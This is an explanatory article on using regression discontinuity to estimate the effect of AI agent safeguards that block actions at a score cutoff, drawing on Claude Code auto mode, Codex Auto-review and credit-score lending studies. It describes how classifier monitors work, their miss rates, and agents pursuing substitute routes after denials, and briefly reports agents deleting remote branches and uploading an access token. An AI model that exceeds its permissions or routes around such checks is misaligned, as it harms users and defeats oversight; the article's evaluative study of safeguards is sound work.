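# Regression discontinuity at the blocking cutoff of AI agent safeguards

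## How agent safeguards block actions, and why the outcome goes unseen

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by operating software. It reads files, runs commands and sends requests over a network, using each result to choose its next step. Each step is called an action, or tool call, and a session is one run of an agent on a user's task, usually involving many actions. An agent with access to real systems can easily delete a database, so developers add a safeguard, which is a check that runs before an action and can block it.

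Many agent safeguards give each proposed action a danger score and block the action if the score reaches a fixed cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.80, an action scoring 0.79 runs and one scoring 0.80 is blocked. This rule is easy to operate, but it is hard to evaluate because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done. Regression discontinuity, a statistical method that estimates a rule's effect from the jump in outcomes at its cutoff, can recover part of that missing information. How much it recovers depends on the steps the safeguard takes between a proposed action and a block.

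### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has documented one such safeguard at length. Claude Code, its agent for programming work, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company concluded that many people had stopped reading them. Auto mode hands the approvals to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether to allow or block each proposed action. Anthropic was mostly concerned about over-eager agents. Its internal log includes one agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

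Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and actions that match a narrow rule the user has set in advance. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project directory, where the user can review changes through version control. The classifier checks the rest: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, the launch of subordinate agents, and file operations elsewhere on the machine. Statistics on its decisions therefore describe these riskier actions, not agent actions in general.

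The classifier works in two stages. A fast stage generates a single token (a unit of text), "yes" to block or "no" to allow, and is instructed to err towards blocking. A "no" lets the action run, while a "yes" sends the same input to a slower stage, which reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. Both stages see only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent's justifications cannot sway the verdict, and removes the tools' output because it might contain hostile instructions.

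The session continues after a block. The agent receives the denial with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, and it usually tries something else, which makes the block's effect harder to estimate. In the March design, three denials in a row or twenty in total stopped the agent and brought in the user. If no user was available, Claude Code terminated the process.

Anthropic has since changed several of these details. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch for its Pro, Max and Team plans, and by November the product documentation, *Permission modes*, listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. The default classifier model has moved from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. The reason given to the agent is now usually just the name of the rule it broke. When the limit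 of three or twenty denials is reached, Claude Code now goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, the run continues with the action still blocked. Claude Code also denies an action when it receives no verdict, such as when a check on Anthropic's servers times out. An analyst would have to separate out those denials because they don't reflect how dangerous the action looked.

The published pipeline returns only yes or no, but a cutoff requires a numerical score. The fast stage could supply one, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce next, and the probability of "yes" could serve as the score. But a cutoff on that probability would only determine which actions go on to the reasoning stage, which makes the final decision. The alternative is to study a different safeguard that outputs a score.

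A score from this classifier would also depend on what the user asked for, not just on how dangerous the action is. In its configuration reference, Anthropic distinguishes hard rules, which block an action whatever the user wants, from soft rules, which a sufficiently specific request can lift. A force push, which overwrites the history of a shared repository, stays blocked if the user only asked the agent to clean up, but goes through if the user asked for a force push of that branch. The same command could therefore get very different scores in two sessions.

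### The missing outcome

At the moment of decision, every action has two potential outcomes: the harm that follows if the safeguard allows it, and the harm that follows if the safeguard blocks it. Write Y(0) for harm if allowed and Y(1) for harm if blocked, and let D equal 1 for a blocked action and 0 for an allowed one. The session log then contains

Y = (1 − D) · Y(0) + D · Y(1)

and the effect of blocking that action is Y(1) − Y(0). For an allowed action the log holds Y(0), for a blocked action Y(1), and for no action both. It is tempting to set Y(1) to zero on the grounds that a blocked action cannot hurt anyone. The agent carries on after a denial, though, and may do similar damage by another route, or leave a database half converted because the safeguard stopped the second of two steps.

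Research on bail has the same gap. An American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the court learns whether the defendant would have come back for the hearing only if the judge chose release. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "selective labels" for outcomes recorded only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. Judges tend to jail the defendants they consider riskier, so the conduct of those released is a poor guide to what the others would have done. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines whether an algorithm could make better release decisions than judges. When the algorithm favoured releasing someone whom the judge had jailed, there was no outcome to check it against.

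The same problem arises wherever an organisation's decisions screen people in or out, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out. Lenders, for example, see defaults only on the loans they grant. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) writes the observed outcome as the decision (1 for release, 0 for detention) multiplied by the true outcome. A jailed defendant is therefore recorded as a zero, just like a defendant who was released and behaved well. Safeguard logs can be misread in the same way. An analyst who takes the absence of harm after a block as evidence that the action was harmless will think the safeguard too strict, while one who assumes that every block prevented harm will think it highly effective.

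Agent safeguards are easier to study than bail decisions in one respect and harder in another. An operator can log everything that went into a classifier's verdict, whereas a judge may react to a defendant's manner in court, which no dataset records. However, a researcher studying bail knows the outcome under detention, because a jailed defendant cannot miss a hearing. With an agent, someone has to measure any harm that follows a block. Blocks are not rare events, at least at the payroll company Gusto, where Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one denial.

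### What the published figures measure

A classifier is usually described by two error rates: the false positive rate, which is the share of benign actions it blocks, and the false negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Anthropic's March post reports both rates for the fast stage alone and for the full pipeline.

| | False positives, real internal traffic (10,000 actions) | False negatives, real overeager actions (52) | False negatives, synthetic data theft (1,000) |
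|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage clears about 19 of every 20 benign actions that the fast stage flags, but it also releases some dangerous ones. Anthropic found that in most of these misses, the classifier had correctly recognised the danger but wrongly treated a vague request as consent to something drastic. The 17% miss rate is based on nine actions out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 9% and 30%. It also comes from the March version of the classifier, before the model changed and before Anthropic hardened the classifier against attacks supplied by Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

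Better-measured error rates would still not show what share of blocked actions would have done harm, because that share also depends on how common dangerous actions are among those the classifier reviews. If one in 100 is dangerous, the full pipeline's rates imply that about 68% of blocks fall on a dangerous action. At one in 1,000 the figure is 17%, and at one in 10,000 it is 2%. The March post doesn't give this base rate. The label "dangerous" in these tests also doesn't mean that an action caused damage. Anthropic collected the 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. The refused actions never ran, so their outcomes are unknown, and the test set has a selective labels problem of its own.

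In August Anthropic added an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the permission prompt in front of each tester changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison is fair because both judged identical commands. However, the experiment measured only detection, since the dangerous commands never ran even when testers approved them. The commands were also deliberately blatant, unlike the doubtful actions that score near a safeguard's cutoff.

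Anthropic's comparison of real sessions comes closer to measuring outcomes. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleted rows in a production database. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manual approval sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

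Users were not assigned to a mode at random, so the difference between the modes may have other causes. Auto mode was not yet the default in those months, and the people who switched it on may have had different projects, habits and tolerance for risk from those who kept approving actions by hand. It is unclear which way this would bias the result. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often the pipeline flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions and 63 in each did serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the percentages would be 6.3 and 2.4 even though both modes did serious harm equally often. A randomised trial would remove both doubts, but it would still compare two whole ways of working and would not show what the actions blocked by the classifier would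 have done.

In a sandbox, a researcher can let the forbidden action happen. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, built a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and ran the same prompts in two versions of it, one that blocked violations and one that recorded them and let them complete. On prompts that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases in the blocking version and completed one in 41% of cases in the permissive version. This is the right design for seeing both potential outcomes, but the numbers should be treated with caution. The study tested two old open-weight models on a single kind of payment. In the paper's example, the agent also makes a different first move in each version, which should not happen if the prompts were identical and the model's output deterministic,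 as intended. A simulated bank also can't reproduce the mix of tasks and systems in which people actually use agents, which is what matters most about a real deployment.

The remaining option is to use logs of real sessions and estimate the missing outcomes statistically. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the analyst can in general only bound the answer if decision-makers may have acted on information missing from the data. A single figure requires two assumptions. The recorded information must account for any relevant difference between cases with and without outcomes, and every kind of case must have had a real chance of getting through, which statisticians call overlap. A fully logged safeguard largely meets the first assumption. It violates overlap by construction, because a rule that blocks everything at or above 0.80 never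 lets an action with a score of 0.95 run. Any estimate for such actions has to extrapolate from safer ones. The logs contain allowed and blocked actions with nearly the same score only right around the cutoff.

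## How lending studies use credit-score cutoffs

Lending data has the same structure as data from AI agent safeguards. A lender scores each applicant, approves those at or above a cutoff and rejects the rest, so two people with almost the same score can get opposite decisions. Economists compare such people to learn how a loan affects a borrower's finances. They took the method from educational psychology.

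In 1960 the psychologists Thistlethwaite and Campbell studied whether winning an academic distinction changes what students later think and achieve. The National Merit programme gave a Certificate of Merit to every student who scored above a set mark on an aptitude test, as Dunning explains in a textbook chapter on the method. Certificate holders were stronger students to begin with, so comparing all of them with all other students would be misleading. Thistlethwaite and Campbell instead studied near winners of the scholarship, 5,126 of whom had received certificates, and looked for a jump in later outcomes at the qualifying score. They called this regression-discontinuity analysis. The regression describes how the average outcome varies with the score, which statisticians now call the running variable, and the discontinuity is a break in that curve at the cutoff. Lee and Lemieux, in their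 survey of the method, credit the 1960 paper with introducing it.

### Why the jump measures an effect

Four decades later Hahn, Todd and Van der Klaauw (2001), in *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects with a Regression-Discontinuity Design*, worked out when such a jump measures a causal effect. Let S be the score and c the cutoff. As before, D marks who receives the treatment, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without it, but the treatment here is approval of a loan. In the simplest case the rule has no exceptions, so D = 1 whenever S ≥ c and D = 0 otherwise. Write E[Y | S = s] for the average observed outcome among people with score s. The quantity to estimate is

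τ = lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s]

The first term, the right-hand limit, is the value the average outcome approaches as the score falls toward the cutoff. The left-hand limit is the value it approaches as the score rises toward the cutoff.

The analyst can interpret τ as an effect under the continuity assumption, which says that E[Y(1) | S = s] and E[Y(0) | S = s] are both continuous at the cutoff c. If the outcome is bankruptcy, this means that the bankruptcy rate would change smoothly with the score around c if the lender approved everybody, and also if it approved nobody.

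- Above the cutoff everyone gets a loan, so the observed average is E[Y(1) | S = s], and by continuity its limit is E[Y(1) | S = c].
- Below the cutoff nobody gets a loan, so the observed average is E[Y(0) | S = s], and by continuity its limit is E[Y(0) | S = c].
- Subtracting gives τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = c], the average effect of a loan on people who score exactly at the cutoff.

The second line is the key step because it relies on continuity. Everyone with a score of exactly c gets a loan, so the data contain no direct measurement of E[Y(0) | S = c]. Continuity lets the analyst take that value from people who scored just below c. This assumption replaces overlap, the presence of people with and without loans at the same score, which a strict cutoff rules out.

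The continuity assumption allows the outcome to depend heavily on the score. People with better scores may be much less likely to go bankrupt, as long as the difference in risk between two applicants shrinks to zero as their scores converge. The assumption fails if something else changes at the same score. For example, if a lender offers debt counselling to everyone it turns down, the jump in the outcome at the cutoff combines the effects of the loan and the counselling. The assumption can also fail if applicants can push their scores just over the cutoff. In a fuzzy design, where crossing the cutoff only makes approval more likely, the analyst divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the approval rate.

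### Estimating the jump

Comparing average outcomes for people a little above and a little below the cutoff can give a misleading estimate of a loan's effect, because people above the cutoff have better scores. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who score at least 600. Without a loan, 3% of people with a score of 600 would go bankrupt within a year, and the rate falls by 0.02 percentage points for every extra point of score. A loan adds one percentage point to anyone's risk. If applicants are spread evenly over the scores, the bankruptcy rate is 3.5% both among those up to 50 points below the cutoff and among those up to 50 points above it. The difference is zero even though the loans raised the risk of bankruptcy, because the approved applicants' better scores exactly offset the increase.

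Local linear estimation deals with the slope. The analyst first chooses a bandwidth, h, and drops everyone whose score is more than h from the cutoff. The remaining people get weights, usually from a triangular kernel, which gives full weight at the cutoff, half weight at a distance of h/2 and none at h. The analyst then fits a straight line on each side separately, choosing a and b to minimise

Σ K((Sᵢ − c)/h) · (Yᵢ − a − b(Sᵢ − c))²

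where K is the weight and the sum runs over the people on that side. Because the equation measures scores from the cutoff, a is the height of the line at the cutoff. The estimate of τ is a from the right-hand line minus a from the left-hand line. In the invented example, the left-hand line reaches the cutoff at 3% and the right-hand line at 4%, so the gap is the true effect of one point.

The relationship between scores and outcomes is usually curved, so choosing a bandwidth means trading bias against variance. A wide bandwidth adds bias because a straight line fits a curve poorly, making the estimate at the cutoff too high or too low. Narrowing it improves the fit but leaves fewer people in the sample, so the estimate varies more by chance. For a local linear fit, the bias grows roughly with h² and the variance with 1/(nh), where h is the bandwidth and n is the sample size. Halving the bandwidth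 therefore cuts the bias to about a quarter and doubles the variance. The bandwidth that minimises the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to n to the power −1/5, so it halves only when the sample is 32 times as large.

Standard software estimates the curvature and noise from the data and uses them to suggest a bandwidth. Careful analysts also report results at other bandwidths, since an effect that appears at only one may be an artifact of the fit.

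### Payday loans and bankruptcy in Texas

*Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?* (Skiba and Tobacman, 2019) applied the method to an American payday lender. A payday loan is a small, expensive loan that the borrower repays from their next paycheck. The lender's average loan was about $300, and it charged 18% of the amount borrowed. The usual term was two weeks, so the annual rate was 468%.

The lender's outlets sent each application to Teletrack, a credit bureau, and received a decision within minutes. Neither the applicant nor the clerk learned the score or the cutoff. The lender rejected 99.6% of first-time applicants who scored below the cutoff and approved 96.9% of those who scored above it, so the discontinuity is nearly sharp. Skiba and Tobacman used only each person's first application because the lender knew more about returning customers and departed from the score more often for them.

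Their data cover all 145,159 people who first applied at the company's Texas outlets between September 2000 and August 2004. They matched these applicants by name, postcode and the last four digits of the social security number to the 556,767 personal bankruptcies filed in Texas from 2000 to 2006. The study was possible because the court records list a bankruptcy whether or not the person ever got a payday loan.

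Among the 31,892 applicants within half a standard deviation of the cutoff, approval raised the bankruptcy rate over the following year by an estimated 2.29 percentage points. The rate among rejected applicants in that range was 1.86%, so the estimated increase would more than double it. The estimate comes from a regression that fitted a fourth-degree polynomial instead of a straight line on each side of the cutoff and controlled for the applicants' background and month of application. The same regression gives very different estimates over other ranges of scores.

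| Scores included | Applicants | Estimated change in one-year bankruptcy rate (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 145,159 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Within 0.5 standard deviations | 31,892 | 2.29 | 0.99 |
| Within 0.05 standard deviations | 3,328 | −2.16 | 16.76 |

The narrowest sample contains roughly 90 bankruptcies, far too few to estimate two fourth-degree curves reliably. The middle row also warrants caution, because the raw bankruptcy rates in that sample are 1.86% below the cutoff and 2.06% above, only 0.2 percentage points apart. Most of the estimated jump must therefore come from how the fitted curves bend near the cutoff, and a fourth-degree curve can bend sharply at the edge of its data. The raw rates very close to the cutoff, 1.82% below and 3.32% above, provide some support for a real jump.

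Skiba and Tobacman acknowledge that their estimates are fragile. When they used two standard procedures to choose the bandwidth, the bias-corrected one-year estimates ranged from 0.41 to 1.05 percentage points, and some were not clearly different from zero. Across specifications, they report increases in bankruptcy of between 21% and 185%, and in their conclusion they describe an increase of about one percentage point. The evidence that bankruptcy rises is stronger than the evidence that it doubles.

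They could not test the continuity assumption directly, because it concerns outcomes that nobody observes, so they checked whether 16 background characteristics jumped at the cutoff. The balance was reasonable but imperfect. Approved applicants were slightly older, had a little more in the bank and had lived longer at their current address. People with more money and a settled address should go bankrupt less often, so these differences would probably make the loans look less harmful than they were. Balance on recorded characteristics makes the assumption more believable but can't prove it, since applicants may also differ in ways the lender never recorded.

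A $300 loan could contribute to bankruptcy because the first approval led to much more borrowing. Within a year, approved applicants had made about five more applications to the company than rejected ones, borrowed $1,837 more and paid $298 more in charges. Skiba and Tobacman calculate that those charges added about 7% to the yearly interest on a typical bankrupt applicant's unsecured debts, which they think could be enough to push a household already in trouble into bankruptcy. The estimate measures the effect of a first approval together with everything that followed from it. Some rejected applicants presumably borrowed from a competitor, which would make the difference between the two groups smaller than the difference between having access to payday loans and having none.

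### Damage to other debts

*How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?* (Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, 2019) could follow rejected applicants to other lenders. It used data that the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, had collected on 99% of the payday loans made in 2012 and 2013. Eleven large lenders also supplied their rejected applications, every applicant's score and the cutoff in force. Each lender had built its own scoring model, and customers knew neither the formula nor the cutoff. The researchers linked the applicants to their credit files and pooled 735,192 first-time applicants, measuring each score from that lender's cutoff.

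Gathergood and colleagues defined the treatment as getting a payday loan from any lender within seven days of the first application. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of getting a loan by 45 percentage points, far less than the jump in approvals at the Texas lender. Some lenders ran further checks on applicants who scored above the cutoff, and some applicants who scored below it got a loan elsewhere. The design is therefore fuzzy, so the estimates divide the jump in each outcome by the jump in borrowing. They used a triangular kernel and a bandwidth chosen from the data, and equal weights gave very similar results.

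Over the next six months, a payday loan increased the number of other credit applications by 0.59, from a base of 1.15, but had no measurable effect on missed payments on other debts. Between six and twelve months after the application, the chance of missing such a payment rose by 31 percentage points, or 67% of its baseline. Monthly estimates show that borrowers were slightly less likely to default on other debts or exceed an overdraft limit for the first two or three months, presumably because they had cash in hand. They did considerably worse afterwards, so the loans would have looked helpful in a study that stopped after three months.

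The researchers also estimated the jump in the same outcomes before anyone had applied. Since a loan cannot affect earlier outcomes, a jump there would have meant that people on the two sides of the cutoff already differed. The estimates were close to zero. Because some of the 17 main outcomes would look significant by chance, the researchers counted a result only if its p-value was below 0.001. The p-value for the increase in missed payments was well below that. The large sample and the check on earlier outcomes make the increase stronger evidence of harm than the Texas estimate, although it concerns missed payments and not bankruptcy.

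Results for credit cards in Mexico are less uniform. In *Sequential Banking*, De Giorgi, Drenik and Seira (2017) studied credit card applications from people who were not yet customers of one of the country's largest banks. They wanted to find out whether a new card makes people default on their existing loans from other banks. They used national credit bureau records, which showed every formal loan each applicant held and its start date.

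Bank A normally required a score of 700. From June to November 2011 it lowered the cutoff to 670 to reach people whom banks had previously turned away. At each cutoff, the approval rate jumped by about 45 percentage points from close to zero. The bank also checked income and credit history, so it still rejected many applicants who scored above the cutoff.

The main outcome was default within 18 months, meaning that the applicant fell at least three months behind on any card they already held when applying. At the 670 cutoff, 20% of applicants just below the line defaulted on such a card. Scoring above the cutoff added 8.7 percentage points. Dividing by the jump in approvals gives an effect of 18.6 points for people the bank approved because they cleared the cutoff. The standard error is 7.3 points, so effects from about 4 to 33 points are plausible. At the 700 cutoff, approval lowered default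 on existing cards by 5.9 points, with a standard error of 3.0. The published version, *The Extension of Credit with Nonexclusive Contracts and Sequential Banking Externalities* (2023), reports nearly identical effects. It attributes the difference between the cutoffs to how people used the new card: those with higher scores used it to smooth payments on their existing loans, while those with lower scores took on more debt.

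Pooling the two cutoffs would have hidden the contrast between them. The combined effect of scoring above the line is 0.4 points, with a standard error of 1.5, which looks like no effect. The cutoffs applied in different months, so a change in the economy could in principle explain the contrast. De Giorgi and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the months on either side of the switch and found similar effects. Still, the evidence comes from one bank and one switch, and the sample around 670 is small.

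### The effect of approval and the default rate of new loans

De Giorgi and colleagues also looked at default on all cards, including any opened after the application. On this measure, the effect of approval at the 670 cutoff rises to 26 points, partly because an approved applicant has one more card to default on.

Researchers can use a credit-score cutoff to study how approval changes an applicant's life. They need an outcome that exists on both sides of the cutoff, such as bankruptcy, a missed payment on another debt or default on an older card. Courts and credit bureaus record these for both approved and rejected applicants, so researchers can measure the jump at the cutoff by comparing the same outcome among similar applicants on either side.

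The other is how many of the people who only just qualify will fail to repay the new loan. This matters most to a lender deciding whether to move its cutoff, and at the Texas lender it was a pressing concern: within a year of their first loan, more than 30% of borrowers had a loan that the company wrote off. That figure covers borrowers at every score. The relevant number for the cutoff is the default rate among approved applicants as their scores come down to c:

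lim(s↓c) E[default on the new loan | S = s, approved]

Default on the loan itself can be measured only above the cutoff because, as Gathergood and colleagues point out, rejected applicants have no loan on which to miss a payment. If an analyst records their defaults as zero and the lender applies the cutoff strictly, the jump at the cutoff equals the default rate just above it. If that rate is 25%, a quarter of borrowers just above the cutoff failed to repay, but the analyst cannot tell from this whether the loan left them worse off, or whether they also fell behind on debts they would otherwise have paid.

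The default rate of just-approved applicants and the effect of approval can lead to different conclusions about lending near the cutoff. Interest and charges may cover the losses on these loans even though the loans push some borrowers into bankruptcy or damage other banks' lending. Measuring the effect of approval requires outcomes from both sides of the cutoff, while the default rate requires none from below it. If applicants' behaviour as borrowers changes smoothly with the score, the default rate also predicts how slightly riskier applicants would repay.

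Applying either calculation to an agent safeguard means swapping the sides of the cutoff. Lenders give high scores to safe applicants and approve those at or above the cutoff, whereas a safeguard gives high scores to dangerous actions and blocks those at or above it. The outcomes of new loans are therefore visible to the right of a lender's cutoff, while the outcomes of allowed actions are visible to the left of a safeguard's. The default rate among just-approved applicants is replaced by the share of allowed actions that cause harm as their scores rise towards the cutoff, which is a left-hand limit. The right-hand limit minus the left-hand limit still measures the treatment effect, but the treatment is now the block.

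## What the comparison measures for agent actions

The measured effect of a block depends on which harm the analyst counts. The narrowest measure counts only the damage done by the scored action itself, such as the rows a delete command removes. A wider measure counts all harm from that action to the end of the session, including harm from whatever the agent tries after a block. The two measures give different estimates from the same log, and an operator can easily mistake one for the other.

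### Harm done by the scored action

Let A equal 1 if the scored action itself does harm and 0 if it does not. Assume for now that the cutoff alone decides blocking, which makes the design sharp. An action that the safeguard blocks never runs, so A is 0 for every action at or above the cutoff, and the right-hand limit is zero by construction. The estimate reduces to

τ_A = 0 − m, where m = lim(s↑c) E[A | S = s]

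The harm rate of allowed actions approaches m as their scores rise to the cutoff. If m is 3.0%, blocking actions at the cutoff lowers the rate of direct harm by 3.0 percentage points.

The analyst needs to fit a line only on the left of the cutoff, because the values on the right are all zero. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2023) describes the same situation in data on a Colombian tuition subsidy. No student just outside the eligibility cutoff received the subsidy, so the jump in the share receiving it equals the height of the fitted line at the cutoff on the eligible side, 62.5%.

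By itself, m describes only actions that ran. The analyst needs the continuity assumption to conclude that 3.0% of the actions just above the cutoff would also have done harm. This assumption is that the harm rate would pass smoothly through 0.80 if the safeguard allowed every action. Under that assumption, m is the marginal harm rate, the share of actions at the cutoff that cause harm if allowed.

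A badly built score can break the assumption. Suppose a safeguard starts most commands at 0.50 and adds 0.30 if the command touches a production database. Production commands would then pile up at exactly 0.80, with hardly any at 0.79. If allowed, they might cause harm 12% of the time, compared with 3% for commands just below the cutoff. This difference would not show up in the harm data, because commands at or above the cutoff are blocked and their recorded harm is zero. The analyst can still compare the information available to the safeguard before each decision, such as the tool, the target system and the user's request. A sudden change in that mix at 0.80 would be a sign that the assumption may not hold.

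The comparison also needs actions that score near the cutoff. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a separate condition, requiring the density of the score near the cutoff to be positive. A classifier could give almost every action a score close to 0 or 1, leaving very few around 0.80.

Measuring A also requires tracing each harm to the action that caused it. This is simple when a command deletes a table, but much harder when an agent loosens a permission in one step and exposes a file through it ten steps later. Counting harm over the whole session avoids that attribution but changes what the analyst estimates.

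### Harm over the whole session

Some figures on what agents do after a denial come from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Its Auto-review mode sends actions that would reach outside a restricted environment, or sandbox, to a separate reviewing agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. The reviewer saw 720 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Seven cases are very few, but Trębacz and colleagues also report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of all denials in internal use.

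"Acceptable" is not the same as harmless, and nobody has published how much damage these alternative routes do. The effect of a block therefore has to include them. Let H be all the harm in the session from the scored action onwards, and split it into A, the harm from the action itself, and L, the harm from later steps. At the cutoff,

net effect = −m + (λ₁ − λ₀)

where λ₁ is the average later harm after a block and λ₀ is the average later harm when the action runs. The right-hand limit of H is λ₁, which need not be zero.

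In this invented example, the cutoff is 0.80 and no session has more than one harmful event, so the percentages can be added. Just below the cutoff, 3.0% of actions cause harm, and later steps add 0.5 percentage points. Just above it, the same kind of later steps contribute 0.5 percentage points of harm, and the actions that agents substitute for the blocked one add 0.9.

| | Just below 0.80 (allowed) | Just above 0.80 (blocked) | Jump (percentage points) |
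|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from the scored action | 3.0% | 0% | −3.0 |
| Harm from later steps | 0.5% | 1.4% | +0.9 |
| Harm over the session | 3.5% | 1.4% | −2.1 |

The net effect of blocking is 1.4 minus 3.5, or −2.1 percentage points. The marginal harm rate is 3.0%, so substitute actions cancel 30% of the direct benefit. An operator who read the marginal harm rate as the rate of harms prevented would expect 30 fewer harms per 1,000 blocks at the cutoff, but the true figure is 21.

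The bottom row requires no attribution because it uses only the total harm in each session. For the other rows, the analyst has to separate the action's own harm from later harm, but only on the left, since all the harm on the right comes from later steps. The analyst cannot tell from the log how much of the 1.4% on the right would have happened anyway and how much came from substitutes. The 0.9 is the net change in later harm, so substitutes could have caused more harm than that, with sessions that ended early offsetting some of it.

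Blocks that end sessions early can make the net reduction in harm larger than the marginal harm rate. If every block ended the session immediately, the net effect would be −3.5 points, because blocking would prevent both the 3.0 points of harm from the blocked action and the 0.5 points that later steps usually cause. Blocks at the cutoff could also do more harm than good, for example if blocking the second half of a database conversion usually left the data unusable and raised later harm by more than 3.0 points.

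The net effect is the better guide for deciding whether to move the cutoff. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.81 would allow a narrow band of extra actions, about 3 in 100 of which would do harm in the example. But the agent would no longer take the substitute actions that blocking provoked, some of them harmful, so total harm would rise by only about 2.1 per 100 newly allowed actions. The marginal harm rate is more useful for judging the score itself, for example whether an action that scores 0.80 is as dangerous as the designers intended.

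The net effect also depends on how the safeguard delivers a block. In OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the denial comes with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by another route. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. If a developer rewrote that instruction, or changed the number of denials after which a session stops, later harm could change even though the scores, the cutoff and the marginal harm rate stayed the same. An estimate from before the change would no longer describe the safeguard.

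Each retry receives a score of its own, so an analyst who counts retries as separate cases biases the comparison.

### Overrides and other rules

Few deployed safeguards decide by the cutoff alone. In Claude Code, a user's deny rules block an action in every permission mode, and ask rules prompt the user even in auto mode. OpenAI monitors how often users override Auto-review's decisions. The same is true on social media. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied a Facebook classifier that deletes comments scoring above a cutoff. Comments below the cutoff could still be deleted after user reports, and other automated systems could keep comments above it from being deleted.

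These exceptions make the design fuzzy. Suppose the log still shows harm in 3.5% of sessions just below the cutoff and 1.4% just above, but users now override 10% of blocks and other rules block 5% of actions below the cutoff. The probability of a block then jumps from 0.05 to 0.90, and the analyst divides one jump by the other:

(1.4 − 3.5) / (0.90 − 0.05) = −2.1 / 0.85 ≈ −2.5 points

The −2.1 is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of scoring at or above the cutoff whether or not the block stands. It measures what the rule achieves in practice, overrides included. The −2.5 is the effect of an actual block, but only for compliers, the actions that the safeguard blocks if they reach 0.80 and lets run if they do not. Compliers make up 85% of the actions at the cutoff. The −2.5 does not cover the 10% whose block users would override or the 5% that another rule would block at any score.

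Blocked actions that users choose to allow could well be safer than the rest, since the user has looked at them and wants them to run. They could also be less safe, if people approve whatever interrupts them. The analyst therefore shouldn't assume that blocking them would have had the same effect as blocking the rest. Overrides also change the simpler calculation for harm from the scored action, because some actions above the cutoff now run and the right-hand limit is no longer zero.

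An operator can remove the exceptions caused by deny rules by running the rules over every action on both sides of the cutoff and dropping the matches. This works because a deny rule matches a command regardless of the classifier's score. The operator can't do the same for overrides, because nobody knows whether the user would have overridden a block on an action that scored 0.79 and ran.

The interpretation of the −2.5 requires two further assumptions.

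- No action may respond to the cutoff in reverse, running if it scores above 0.80 but meeting a block if it scores below. This could happen if high-scoring actions went to the user, who approved some of them, while slightly lower-scoring ones went to an automatic check that refused them.
- Reaching the cutoff may affect harm only through the block itself. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), a review of the method, puts it this way: once the treatment received is known, the assignment must have no effect of its own.

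Agent safeguards could easily violate the second assumption. A user who overrides a block has just learned that the agent tried something risky, and may watch the rest of the session more closely. Suppose this extra attention lowers harm by one point in the overridden sessions. Those sessions are 10% of the total, so the attention accounts for 0.1 of the 2.1 points. The true effect of a block on compliers would then be −2.0 divided by 0.85, or about −2.4 points instead of −2.5. The error is small here but grows quickly as the jump in blocking shrinks.

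### A cutoff that only triggers a second check

The jump in blocking could be very small in a two-stage safeguard. If an operator placed a cutoff on the fast stage of Claude Code's auto mode, an action that just reached the cutoff would go to the reasoning stage, which would usually let it run.

Based on auto mode's published error rates, only about 5% of the benign actions that the fast stage flags end up blocked (0.4% out of 8.5%). The share is probably even lower at the cutoff, because actions that barely meet it should look milder than the average flagged action. Codex has a similar structure, but its actions go to the reviewer when they leave the sandbox, not when they score above a cutoff. In the snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions it reviewed.

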